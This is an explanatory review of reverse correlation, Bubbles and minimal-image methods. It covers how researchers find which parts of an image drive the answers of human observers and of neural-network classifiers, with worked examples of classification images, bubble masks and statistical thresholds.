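# Bubbles, reverse correlation and minimal images: finding the visual evidence that people and neural networks use

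## Asking which part of an image an observer uses

Reverse correlation, Bubbles and minimal images are experimental methods for finding out which parts of an image lead an observer to a particular answer about it. The observer is whatever gives the answer, usually a person or a neural network, which is a program that learns to label images from many labelled examples. In all three methods, a researcher alters an image many times, collects the observer's answers to the altered versions, and uses them to work out which parts of the image mattered. Reverse correlation is the oldest of the three. It began in 1971 with experiments in which people listened for tones in noise, and was later used to study vision. Researchers have since applied all three methods to neural networks. The observer can also be a mathematical model or an animal. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used Bubbles with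 pigeons and found that the birds told faces apart by features that overlapped with those people had used.

A person and a network that both label a photograph "eagle" may have used different parts of it. If the person used the hooked beak, the network might have used the beak too, or the texture of the feathers, or the empty sky behind the bird.

The network in this example is an image classifier. It takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, with the probabilities adding up to one. It labels the image with the most probable class, even if that probability is not very high. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46. These probabilities are convenient for experiments because a small change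 to the image can move them without changing the label. A person just says "ladybug", so experimenters have to average over many trials or many people to measure human performance as finely.

### What accuracy, reports and eye movements leave open

Two observers can be equally accurate for different reasons. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on categories such as "horse". The researchers then computed attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Their technique divides the output among the pixels, so the scores add up to it. On some horse photographs, the network's high scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher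 vector model's lay in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source.

A map of this kind is a hypothesis about the classifier, and the researchers tested it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but left the neural network's nearly unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Accuracy on the collection's own test pictures had not revealed this reliance on the tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the same sort of failure in a competition-winning classifier that recognized boats by the water and trains by the rails. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's maps across the whole collection, they found that it also used irrelevant evidence, identifying some aeroplanes by the padding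 at the edges of the picture.

The testing matters because different methods of scoring pixels can disagree. Kelly and Chockler took the pixel rankings from three methods and, for each, restored pixels to a blank image in ranked order until the classifier returned its original label. This took about 4% of the image on average with their own method, ReX, and about 14% with the popular method LIME. With Grad-CAM, it took about 2,600 pixels on one network and 30,000 on another.

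People can be asked which part of an image they used, and they seem to have more insight into their own mental processes than Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded. *Telling More Than We Can Know* reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their answers, and that they are sometimes unaware that a stimulus affected them at all. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then say how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The reported weights correlated with the weights that a model recovered from the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

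It is doubtful how far this carries over to recognizing an eagle. Renters weigh named attributes, such as size and kitchen quality, at their own pace. Morris and colleagues contrast such choices with the computations of early vision, which nobody can report. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, likewise assume, without testing it, that people cannot consciously access the information they use to recognize an object. People can also be confident in reports that are wrong. In the experiment behind *People confabulate with high confidence*, participants attended to one of two objects, a brain–computer interface decoded which one, and on a quarter of the trials the participants saw a misleading cue about it. When the internal evidence for their choice was weak, they tended to misreport what they had attended to. Even when reports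 are accurate, a researcher can learn this only by comparing them with an independent measure of what the person used, and for vision that measure is still missing.

Eye movements only partly show which part of an image an observer uses, because people can look at one place and take in another. When free to look anywhere, Western observers mostly look at the eyes of a face, and East Asian observers look more at the nose, yet the two groups recognize faces equally well. Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the 'Spotlight' Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, showed faces to 30 people from each group through a soft-edged window that followed their gaze. When the window was so small that somebody looking at the nose could see neither the eyes nor the mouth, both groups looked at the eyes and, to some extent, the mouth. When it was large enough to show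 the eyes and mouth to somebody looking at the nose, the East Asian observers went back to looking at the nose. They had probably been using peripheral vision to take in the eyes and mouth all along.

Gaze also depends on things that have little to do with recognition. Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2012), in *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, varied where 20 participants were looking just before a face appeared. Their gaze tended to go to the features furthest from the starting point, and the usual preference for the left eye over the right reversed when they started from the left. A classifier has no gaze to record, because it receives every pixel at once.

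### Four senses of "using" information

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "use", which can stand for at least four different things.

- Information is present in the image if it could help to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. The pattern on the wing distinguishes this eagle from a hawk, whether or not anybody takes notice of it.
- Information is sufficient if the observer still answers correctly when everything else is hidden. The head alone, on a grey background, gets the answer "eagle".
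- Information is necessary if hiding it, and only it, makes the observer go wrong. Without the beak, the answer becomes "hawk".
- Information is used, in the strict sense, if it contributes to the answer when the observer sees the whole image. In the untouched photograph, the beak pushes the observer towards "eagle".

Studies of networks usually replace "correctly" in these definitions with "as before", because they aim to explain the classifier's answer even when it is wrong. They also tend to require that a sufficient set be minimal, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes as containing no redundant pixels.

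Observers can leave much of an image unused. Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, had ten people identify partly visible faces in 5,100 trials each, and worked out which regions went with correct answers. For most participants these were the eyes, and with practice the group relied on the eyes even more. A model with perfect knowledge of the faces and of where they were visible did the same task. It also used the eyes, but it got more from the sides of the face, which people largely neglected. So people's reliance on the eyes did not come simply from the eyes being the most informative part of these pictures.

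A part of an image that is sufficient for a label is not necessarily the part the classifier uses. In a photograph of a ladybug, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" with the rest of the picture blanked out. When they restored a few more pixels, 20 at most, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph restored, it was "ladybug" again. So a fragment that is sufficient by itself can stop being sufficient when other pixels are added, and testing it in isolation reveals little about how the classifier uses it in the full picture. The classifier can also be much less confident about the fragment than about the whole image. In another of their examples, ResNet50 gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.6 for the whole image and 0.04 for the fragment, which counts as sufficient only because no other class had a higher probability.

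Testing for necessity errs in the opposite direction, by missing parts that the observer used. If the beak and the feathers are each enough to identify a bird, hiding either one doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary, although the observer may well have used both. Whole images tend to be redundant in this way. Ullman, Assif and colleagues argue in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* that removing a feature from a full picture of an object has only a small effect, and that the feature's role becomes visible once very little else is left. Sometimes hiding a region does change the answer. When Kelly and Chockler blanked out a set of pixels around the muzzle of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified the image as a guenon, a different monkey. It seems reasonable to infer that the classifier had been using the muzzle, but the blank patch was also new to the picture and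 may have had its own effect.

Finding the smallest sufficient or necessary set with certainty would also generally require trying an enormous number of combinations. An image divided into just 100 pieces has about 10<sup>30</sup> of them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore uses approximate searches, one for each kind of set, even though researchers can query a network as many times as they like. The search is harder still with people, who get tired after a few thousand trials.

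### Adding noise, opening holes, shrinking the picture

The obvious shortcut is for the researcher to choose which parts of the image to hide. Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions*, describe how sports scientists did this with films of tennis players. They removed the arm and racquet, for example, and checked whether viewers could still predict the direction of the shot. Jalali, Martin and colleagues point out that the result depends on the researcher's hunches about where the useful information is. The method therefore can't reveal the importance of a part that the researcher didn't think to remove.

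The three procedures avoid this by altering the image either at random or systematically. In the visual version of the noise method, the researcher adds a new pattern of random speckle to the image on every trial, then compares the patterns that went with one answer to those that went with another. In Bubbles, from 2001, a grey mask covers the image except for small, soft-edged openings at random places, and the researcher tallies which places were visible when the observer was right. In the search for minimal images, which Ullman and colleagues published in 2016, the researcher crops or blurs a picture step by step to find the smallest fragments that people can still recognize.

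The noise method is additive, showing the observer the image plus noise, while Bubbles is multiplicative, showing the image times a mask. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0 hides it, and values in between fade it. An image of only four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), can serve as an example.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
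| Noise | +5 | −10 | +8 | −3 |
| Image plus noise | 15 | 70 | 68 | 17 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Image times mask | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Here the hidden pixels turn black. Bubbles experiments normally turn them mid-grey instead, by multiplying each pixel's difference from grey by the mask and adding the result to grey. With grey at 50, the four pixels become 10, 50, 55 and 50.

The difference matters most where the image is featureless. Suppose all four pixels start out grey, at 50. Adding the noise gives 55, 40, 58 and 47, a faint pattern that an observer might take for part of an eagle. Applying the grey mask leaves every pixel at 50, whatever the mask. Noise can therefore reveal what an observer is looking for even where the image does not contain it, while a mask can reveal only which parts of the image help the observer to answer.

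Minimal images are made by cropping a picture and lowering its resolution. Cropping is the same as applying a mask with a single rectangular opening. Lowering the resolution mixes neighbouring pixels, which is neither adding nor masking. Averaged in pairs, the four pixels above become 45, 45, 40 and 40, so the whole picture is still there, but with less detail.

Each procedure produces a picture of "what the observer uses", but it is not obvious that these pictures show the same thing. A fragment that people recognize by itself is by definition sufficient for recognition, but they may not use it when they see the full photograph. The same is true of a part that helped them when it showed through a hole in a mask.

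Ullman and colleagues found that human recognition fell sharply after a tiny change to a minimal image, while the computer models they tested showed a much smaller drop. They concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the models lacked. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes the fragments in that comparison as human-selected. A network whose recognition drops just as sharply, but at different fragments, could have shown the same small drop on the human-selected ones.

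## Added noise and classification images, from 1971

### From faint tones to misaligned lines

In 1965 Albert Ahumada was a graduate student in a hearing laboratory and needed a thesis topic. In a standard experiment of the time, a listener heard noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and said whether the tone was there. The heads of the laboratory suggested that Ahumada record the noise and look for features that correlated with the listener's answers. When a listener reports a tone in plain noise, the noise may by chance have sounded like one.

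Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recalls that the tones were at first so faint that he could find no trace of them in the digitized tapes. He got results by narrowing the band of noise, playing the same tape many times to get an average rating, and measuring only the energy around the tone's frequency. By 1971 he and Lovell were generating the sounds by computer, so they knew how much energy each sound contained at each frequency. They then used regression to find the weight for each frequency that best predicted the listener's ratings. Energy at the tone's frequency made listeners more likely to report a tone, and energy at some other frequencies made them less likely to. The weights also differed between trials with a tone and trials without one, which would not happen if listeners added up the energy with fixed weights.

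Ahumada brought the method to vision in 1996. The observer saw two lines side by side in noise and had to say whether the right one was level with the left or one pixel higher. After 1,600 trials, Ahumada mapped the places where the noise had affected the answers. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the information in the stimulus, would have ignored it. The human observer (listed as AJA, so presumably Ahumada himself) gave weight to both lines. He was apparently comparing them, which makes sense for someone unsure exactly where on the screen the lines are.

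### Sorting the noise by answer

Ahumada's map is a classification image, which shows how added noise at each place pushed the observer towards one answer or the other. The usual experiment has two signals, X and Y, such as a level line and a raised one. On each trial the researcher shows one of them at random with a fresh pattern of noise, and records the pattern and whether the observer answers "X" or "Y". The researcher adjusts the contrast of the signals to keep the observer right about 75% of the time, because the noise hardly affects the answers when the signals are too strong, and the observer is mostly guessing when they are too weak.

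The researcher then sorts the noise patterns into four groups, by signal and answer, and averages each group pixel by pixel. N<sub>XY</sub> is the average noise on trials where the signal was X and the observer answered "Y", and the other three names work the same way. The classification image is

C = (N<sub>XX</sub> + N<sub>YX</sub>) − (N<sub>XY</sub> + N<sub>YY</sub>)

or the noise that went with "X" minus the noise that went with "Y". Where C is positive, extra brightness made the observer more likely to answer "X". Where it is negative, extra brightness favoured "Y", and where it is close to zero, the noise had no consistent effect.

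This formula gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, although at 75% correct there are only a third as many. Ahumada had noticed that the averages from errors gave clearer pictures. Errors are informative because the noise usually has to outweigh the signal to cause one. Ahumada admits that the weighting was at first arbitrary, but he later showed that it is close to the best when the two signals are equally common and equally hard.

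### The linear observer and its template

What C reveals depends on how the observer arrives at an answer. The simplest model is the linear observer, which Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, describe with the equation

s = I · T + Z

Here I is the image, including the added noise, and T is the template, which has a weight for each pixel. The dot means the observer multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The model includes Z, internal noise that changes randomly from trial to trial, because the same person can give different answers to the same picture. If the total, s, reaches a fixed criterion, the observer answers "X", and otherwise "Y".

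For a linear observer, the expected value of C is kT, the template multiplied by a constant. Take an image of three pixels. Signal X is brighter at pixel 1, signal Y is equally bright at pixel 2, and pixel 3 is the same grey in both. The ideal template is the difference between the two signals, so its weights are 1, −1 and 0. Suppose that an observer relies more on pixel 1, with weights of 2, −1 and 0, has no internal noise, and gets 75% right with each signal. The added noise follows a bell curve at each pixel, with a standard deviation of 10 units of brightness. Ahumada's formulas then give these averages, with C computed from the rounded figures:

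| | Share of trials | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N<sub>XX</sub> | 37.5% | +3.8 | −1.9 | 0 |
| N<sub>XY</sub> | 12.5% | −11.4 | +5.7 | 0 |
| N<sub>YX</sub> | 12.5% | +11.4 | −5.7 | 0 |
| N<sub>YY</sub> | 37.5% | −3.8 | +1.9 | 0 |
| C | | +30.4 | −15.2 | 0 |

The values of C are in the same proportions as the template. If internal noise were as strong as the effect of the added noise, and accuracy stayed at 75%, the values would all shrink by about 30% but keep the same proportions.

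This works because each noise pattern can be split into a multiple of the template and a remainder that adds nothing to s. For this observer, brightening pixel 1 by one unit and pixel 2 by two adds nothing, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, and neither does any change to pixel 3. The remainder therefore can't affect the answer. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, the remainder is also unrelated to the template part, so it averages out to zero in all four groups. Each group's average is then a multiple of the template, positive for "X" answers and negative for "Y" answers. The formula subtracts the negative averages, so all four add up.

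The observer in this example loses little accuracy by relying twice as much on one pixel as on the other. Ahumada measures a template's efficiency by its squared correlation with the ideal template, which is 0.9 here.

People are not quite linear observers, as the 1971 listening experiments had already suggested. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada reanalysed data on aligned and offset lines and could reject the linear model even after fitting it to each person separately. Murray and Gold defend the linear model as a useful first approximation. If it is wrong, C still shows which noise went with which answer, but doesn't fully describe how the observer decides. SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* suggests that C can also be used to test other models, because a good model of the observer should produce a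 similar map.

### Contours in empty space

*Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours* (Gold, Murray and colleagues, 2000) tested whether people use parts of an image where the signals do not differ. Observers were shown Kanizsa squares. A Kanizsa square consists of four discs, one at each corner, each with a wedge cut out. People see a square whose sides run across the blank space between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the sides seem to bulge outwards or inwards, and the observers had to say whether the square was "fat" or "thin".

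Three people did the task with five versions of the figure. They did 10,000 trials for each version, which took six to ten days. In one version, thin curves joined the corners. In another, the gaps were empty, and in two more the square seemed to lie behind a surface with four holes in it. In the last version, the discs all faced the same way, so nobody saw a square.

The ideal observer used the gaps between the discs only when real curves ran through them, because empty gaps were the same grey in the fat and thin figures. Otherwise it used only the cut edges of the discs. The people used even the empty gaps, and their classification images showed the whole vertical sides of the square, much as if real lines had been there. When the discs all faced the same way, the sides disappeared from the classification images, and all three people relied almost entirely on the top-left disc.

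People seem to have treated noise in the gaps as part of the square's edges, so that a dark speck slightly to one side made the square look fatter or thinner. If they had used only the edges of the discs, the gaps would have been blank in the classification image. Earlier experiments had found that people judge these figures better when they see a square, but that could have been because seeing the discs as one object makes people better at using the discs' edges.

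The maps are unlikely to be due to chance. Each contained 10,000 pixels, of which about 10 would pass the threshold that Gold and colleagues used by chance. On average, 327 pixels passed, and the lowest count was 139. Because the maps had been smoothed, false positives would tend to cluster and the count could vary more than usual, but it would be very unlikely to reach even 139. The maps also showed differences between people that their scores could not, since the experimenters kept everybody at 75% correct. One person used both vertical sides of the square, and the other two mostly used the left one. Murray and Gold later ran a similar task with Bubbles.

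### Seeing an S in pure noise

If people can use noise where the signal is blank, the researcher might leave out the signal. The formula then reduces to the average noise when the observer says "yes" minus the average when the observer says "no". Gosselin and Schyns did this in the first experiment of *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). They asked people to look for the letter S in white noise, in which every pixel is random, but never showed them an S. The participants firmly believed they had seen one. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) reports that each participant did 20,000 trials. Each person's classification image contained a recognizable S.

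The S must have come from the participants, because the noise had no letter in it. It is less clear that the map is a picture of an S stored in memory, which is how Gosselin and Schyns interpret it. The participants knew which letter to look for, and *Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) points out that people may develop a special strategy for a known target. Somebody who checked only for a curve at the top and another at the bottom would also produce something like an S. In the second experiment, people reported a smile on a face, but Rieth and colleagues count only the first experiment as a noise-only study.

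To avoid a known target, Rieth and colleagues asked 699 students to look for any face or any letter. After practising with real faces or letters that grew fainter, each student saw the same 480 images of random dark blobs. They reported a target on 32 to 36% of the trials. This rate alone is weak evidence that they saw anything, because the instructions told them to expect a target about half the time. The classification images are better evidence, since pure guessing would not give them any consistent shape. The classification image for letters had dark patches in the centre. The one for faces had scattered patches, with more on the left. A pattern of eyes, nose and mouth appeared only in a further experiment in which every image contained an oval outline. Perhaps the students had been seeing faces in many different parts of the images, and pooling their answers blurred the features together.

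### Why it takes thousands of trials

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 weights to estimate, and each trial adds a single answer. Suppose a linear observer spreads its weight evenly over 400 of those pixels, answers correctly 75% of the time and has no internal noise. Ahumada's formulas imply that it takes about 8,000 trials for the expected value at one of the 400 pixels to reach the level that chance exceeds one time in a thousand. If internal noise affects the observer's answers as much as the added noise does, the number of trials doubles to 16,000. For simpler tasks, SPIE's article gives 2,000 trials as the usual minimum. By contrast, in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) showed a network a million noise images.

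Gold and colleagues smoothed the finished map by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 5-by-5 block around it, which reduces the random variation to less than a quarter of its original size. Getting the same reduction without smoothing would take about 18 times as many trials. But the smoothing also weakens fine detail. It reduces a line one pixel wide to a third of its strength, and a bright line beside an equally strong dark one to about a ninth. Roop and colleagues object that anyone who smooths a map assumes in advance that the observer used no fine detail.

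A researcher can also make the noise coarser before showing it, which leaves fewer independent patches to measure. Murray and Gold suspect that reverse correlation would then need no more trials than Bubbles. But coarse noise can't reveal details finer than its grain, and it may change how people do the task.

Some social psychologists need only a few hundred trials because they start from a picture of a face. In *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, each participant saw 400 pairs of noisy faces. One group chose the face in each pair that looked more like an immigrant, and another group chose the one that looked more like a citizen. Every face was the same average of white men's faces with different noise added. Roop and colleagues, writing about this approach in general, point out that it makes the result look more like the starting face.

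Their own method assumes that the template consists of a few simple wave patterns, and estimates only those. With a simulated observer looking for an S, it produced as good a map from 1,000 trials as the standard method did from 10,000. The gain was smaller with data from five people, who had each looked for faces in about 10,500 images of pure noise. In the best case, the share of a person's answers that the map could predict rose from 56% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The assumption also has to suit the target. A rival method did better when the simulated observer was looking for a single dot, which takes many waves to build.

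### Checking that a map contains anything

People who see faces in noise can also see them in a classification image, so a researcher needs a better test than looking at it. The researcher can shuffle the observer's answers, which breaks their connection with the noise, and compute a new map from them. Doing this a hundred times or more shows what maps look like when they contain no signal. The researcher can then compare the real map with the shuffled maps pixel by pixel, or count how often a shuffled map is as strong overall as the real one.

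The pixel-by-pixel comparison is easy to misread because many points can stand out by chance. In *FastACI*, Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025) present software for reverse correlation with sounds. At each point, the software marks the range containing the middle 90% of the shuffled values. One of their experiments had 5,504 points, so about 550 would fall outside that range by chance. The software does not correct for this, and they recommend that researchers do so unless they set out to test a particular point.

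Another way to test the map is to compute it from, say, nine-tenths of the trials and use it to predict the answers in the rest. Even a perfect map would not predict every answer correctly, because people are inconsistent. Ahumada's method for estimating this inconsistency is to show the same noise twice and count how often the two answers agree. Roop and colleagues did not estimate this limit for their five people, so it is hard to say whether 61% is a poor result or close to the best possible.

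Most of the uses that Osses and colleagues describe involve speech. In one experiment, listeners tell "aba" from "ada" in noise, and the classification image shows which frequencies at which moments make them more likely to give each answer. The software can fit the weights with a penalty for abrupt changes or for using many separate regions, and it sets the strength of the penalty by how well the map predicts answers left out of the fitting. It can also correct for noise that is stronger in some places than others. In the "aba" experiment the noise faded in and out, and without the correction the map had small weights at the beginning and end whether or not listeners used those parts.

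Varying fewer features of the stimulus also reduces the number of trials needed. To study how people tell apart French phrases that sound the same, such as *c'est l'amie* and *c'est la mie*, researchers randomly altered the melody and rhythm of the speech instead of adding noise. This left only 16 weights to estimate, so 800 trials per person were enough.

Osses and colleagues also repeated a 1975 experiment in which Ahumada and two colleagues had extended the 1971 method to cover time as well as frequency. Four people each did 3,200 trials, listening for a tone that lasted a tenth of a second in the middle of half a second of noise. As in 1975, energy at the tone's frequency made them more likely to report it, both when the tone could occur and just afterwards, while energy at neighbouring frequencies made them less likely to. Energy just before the tone could occur made listeners less likely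 to report it in 1975, but more likely to in the repeat. An ideal observer would have used only the energy at the tone's frequency during the tenth of a second when it could occur.

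## Bubbles: recognition through random openings, from 2001

A researcher can also hide most of a picture, instead of adding noise to it, and see which visible parts lead to correct answers. Haig did this in 1985 with faces shown only through small apertures, and found the area around the eyes especially informative. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, turned this into a general method. They thought that people probably use different information to name a face, judge its sex or read its expression, but psychologists had no single method for identifying that information from people's performance.

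Gosselin and Schyns tried the method on these three tasks, using the same faces in each. Bonnar and colleagues, including both of them, describe the procedure step by step.

### Opening holes at five levels of detail

A picture of a face contains information at several levels of detail. A very blurred copy still shows the general layout of light and dark, but eyelashes and the edges of the lips are visible only in a sharp one. A computer can separate these levels into bands that add up to the original picture. Researchers measure how fine a band is in cycles per face, the number of times light and dark alternate across the face.

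Bonnar and colleagues split each face into six spatial-frequency bands. They left the coarsest band visible on every trial because an earlier study had found that it did not help people identify faces. Each of the other five had its own grey mask with randomly placed openings, or bubbles. Each bubble faded to grey along a Gaussian curve, so it had no hard edge that people could mistake for part of the face. The bubbles were larger in the coarser bands so that each revealed three cycles.

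| Band | Cycles per face | Width of a bubble at half strength, as a share of the picture's width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 45–90 | 5% |
| 2 | 22.5–45 | 11% |
| 3 | 11.25–22.5 | 22% |
| 4 | 5.6–11.25 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.8–5.6 | 89% |
| Background | below 2.8 | always visible |

The finer bands had more bubbles, to keep the visible area about the same in every band. A bubble half as wide covers a quarter of the area, so a band with bubbles that size needs four times as many. At that ratio, a face with 33 bubbles would have about 25 in the finest band, and only about one face in ten would have any in band 5. The computer then added the visible parts of all the bands to the background, producing a patchy face that was sharp in some places and blurred or blank in others.

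The observer pressed a key to answer and received no feedback. The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to aim for about 75% correct answers, the same target as in the noise experiments.

Sampling the face in separate bands is more complicated than cutting holes of one size in the original photograph, but small holes would hide the layout of the face and large ones would show several features at once. *Transmission of Facial Expressions of Emotion Co-Evolved with Their Efficient Decoding* points out that sampling all the bands gives people both global and local cues on every trial, so they can use either. The study applied the procedure to seven expressions (six emotions and a neutral face). One experiment used 1,200 trials per expression, or 8,400 in total, and another used 3,000 per expression, or 21,000 in total.

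### Dividing the correct masks by all the masks

The bubbles image shows how often the observer was correct when each place was visible. For a place x in one of the bands, its value is

B(x) = (sum of M(x) over correct trials) ÷ (sum of M(x) over all trials)

where M(x) is the value of the mask at that place, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible. If every place were either hidden or fully visible, the bottom of the fraction would count the trials on which the observer could see x, and the top would count how many of those the observer got right. The ratio is therefore an estimate of the chance of a correct answer given that x is visible. With soft-edged bubbles it becomes a weighted average, in which a trial where x was half visible counts half as much.

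The same quantity can be written as

B(x) = p + (covariance of M(x) with being correct) ÷ (average of M(x))

where p is the observer's overall accuracy. The covariance is positive if the observer tends to be right when x is more visible, and zero if visibility makes no difference. So Bubbles is also a form of reverse correlation, with masks in place of noise, and researchers later scored random masks on neural networks in nearly the same way.

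A hypothetical face with only four places shows what the formula can and cannot identify. Each mask reveals exactly two places, all six possible masks are equally common, and three observers have to choose between "man" and "woman". The first is always right when the left eye is visible, the second when either eye is visible, and the third when both are. Otherwise they guess, and are right half the time.

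| | Uses the left eye | Uses either eye | Needs both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Right eye | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Nose | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mouth | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

For the first observer, the useless places score below the overall accuracy of 0.75. Seeing the nose does no harm, but it uses up one of the two openings, which makes the left eye less likely to be visible. A place's score should therefore be compared with the scores of the other places.

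The second observer can use either eye, so hiding one eye on a complete face would not reveal that the observer uses it. Bubbles reveals both eyes, because the masks often hide one and leave the other visible. But both eyes also stand out for the third observer, who can use them only together. The bubbles image scores each place separately, so it cannot by itself show whether two places are alternatives or work as a pair.

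### Three questions about the same faces

Bonnar and colleagues used greyscale photographs of five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. They matched the hairstyles, lighting and angle of the heads. Forty-five students took part, 15 in each task. They first learned the ten people's names from printed pictures, until they could identify all the faces correctly twice in a row. Each student then did 1,000 trials. The researchers analysed only each person's last 500, when the students were used to the faces and the task, which left 7,500 trials per task.

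| Task | Average number of bubbles | Main regions | Most-used bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | 33 | both eyes, mouth, chin | 3 |
| Man or woman? | 20 | eye on the left of the picture; mouth, except in fine detail | 3 and 4 |
| Expressive or not? | 15 | mouth | 4 |

The faces were the same in all three tasks, so the differences between the maps must come from what people were trying to do. The eyes were prominent when people named a face and almost absent when they looked for an expression. If people simply had a habit of looking at the eyes, or if the eyes stood out in these photographs, the maps would have been similar for every task. The nose was less important than the eyes and mouth in every task. Bonnar and colleagues link the preference for the left eye in the gender task to earlier evidence that the right half of the brain, which receives the left side of what people see, plays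 a larger part in judging faces.

The number of bubbles people need depends on how much information the task requires and on how easy it is to guess correctly. A guess is right half the time when the choice is between "man" and "woman", but only one time in ten when there are ten names. To reach 75% correct, people therefore have to recognize more of the faces in the naming task. The comparison between gender and expression is fairer, since both have two possible answers.

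The tasks differed most in the finest band. In band 4 the maps were much more alike, and Bonnar and colleagues describe them as a holistic skeleton of the face that finer bands flesh out. In *Show me the features!*, Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin (2002) likewise distinguish holistic information from information about separate parts. But a bubble in band 4 was almost half as wide as the picture, so it could hardly reveal an eye without revealing much of the area around it. The maps would therefore have looked somewhat alike even if people had used different features.

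Bubble size also complicates the comparison between bands. Bonnar and colleagues argue that the method does not favour coarse detail. If people had needed only the finest band, they would have done badly until more bubbles showed them more of it, so they had a chance to use every band. But the researchers measured people's use of a band by the area of its significant regions, and this could exaggerate the importance of coarse detail because a small useful feature leaves a wider mark in a coarse band than in a fine one. It would not explain why naming a face depended most on band 3, when band 4 had wider bubbles.

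A separate study also supports the middle bands for expressions. In *Facial expression categorization predominantly relies on mid-spatial frequencies*, Charbonneau, Duncan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied mostly on detail of about 6 to 13 cycles per face, close to the 5.6 to 11.25 cycles of band 4. Their second experiment simulated different viewing distances, which removed fine detail much as real distance does. People did best at simulated distances of 1.2 to 2.4 metres and much worse at distances long enough to remove the middle range.

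Bonnar and colleagues also gave the three tasks to a model they call an ideal observer, which had all the face pictures in memory. On each trial, it applied that trial's bubbles to every stored picture, found the one that best matched the image shown, and gave that picture's name, sex or expression as its answer. The researchers gave the model as many bubbles as people needed to be right 75% of the time, and added noise to bring its accuracy down to 75% too.

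The model's maps correlated only partly with the human ones. People did not always use the places where the pictures differed most. The model treats a face as a set of pixels, while people have years of experience with faces, and a feature that separates these ten people well might be unreliable in everyday life. The set was also small, with ten people photographed under the same lighting, so some of the differences the model used may have been peculiar to them.

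Bonnar and colleagues also combined the bands into one map of where useful information was likely to be, and suggested that people might direct their attention or their eyes to those places. In 2003, researchers reported a strong correlation between people's eye movements and the information that Bubbles revealed. But people can also use information from places they aren't looking at directly, as the East Asian observers did when they looked at the nose while taking in the eyes and mouth.

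### Telling a region from a chance patch

In the 2001 analysis, Bonnar and colleagues tested each location separately, using a threshold that each would pass by chance 1% of the time. As with the noise maps, this would produce some false positives. Because each bubble covers many neighbouring pixels, the false positives form smooth patches that can look like an eyebrow or the corner of a mouth.

The usual correction for many tests treats every pixel as independent. In a map of 200 by 200 pixels (40,000 in all), a score would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations above chance to keep the risk of any false positive at 5%. This is too strict for a smooth map, which has far fewer than 40,000 independent values. In *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*, Chauvin and colleagues (2005) proposed two tests that account for the map's smoothness using random field theory, which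 describes how often a smooth random surface rises above a given height.

The first test looks for high peaks. The researcher expresses each score in standard deviations from its chance level, then finds a threshold t that a map with no real regions would rarely exceed anywhere. For a high threshold on a two-dimensional map, the probability is roughly

P ≈ 0.176 × R × t × e<sup>−t²/2</sup>

where R is the area of the map divided by the square of the smoothing width. If the map is 200 by 200 pixels and the smoothing is 20 pixels wide at half strength, R is 100. A threshold of 3.8 then gives a probability of about 5%. The full formula has small extra terms for the edges of the map, which barely change this result.

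A single pixel passes a threshold of 2.3 by chance about 1% of the time. At that threshold, the same mathematics predicts about three false patches in every map, so testing each pixel separately is risky. The large regions at the eyes and mouth in the 2001 maps are more convincing than a small patch would be, because they recur across bands and fit the task.

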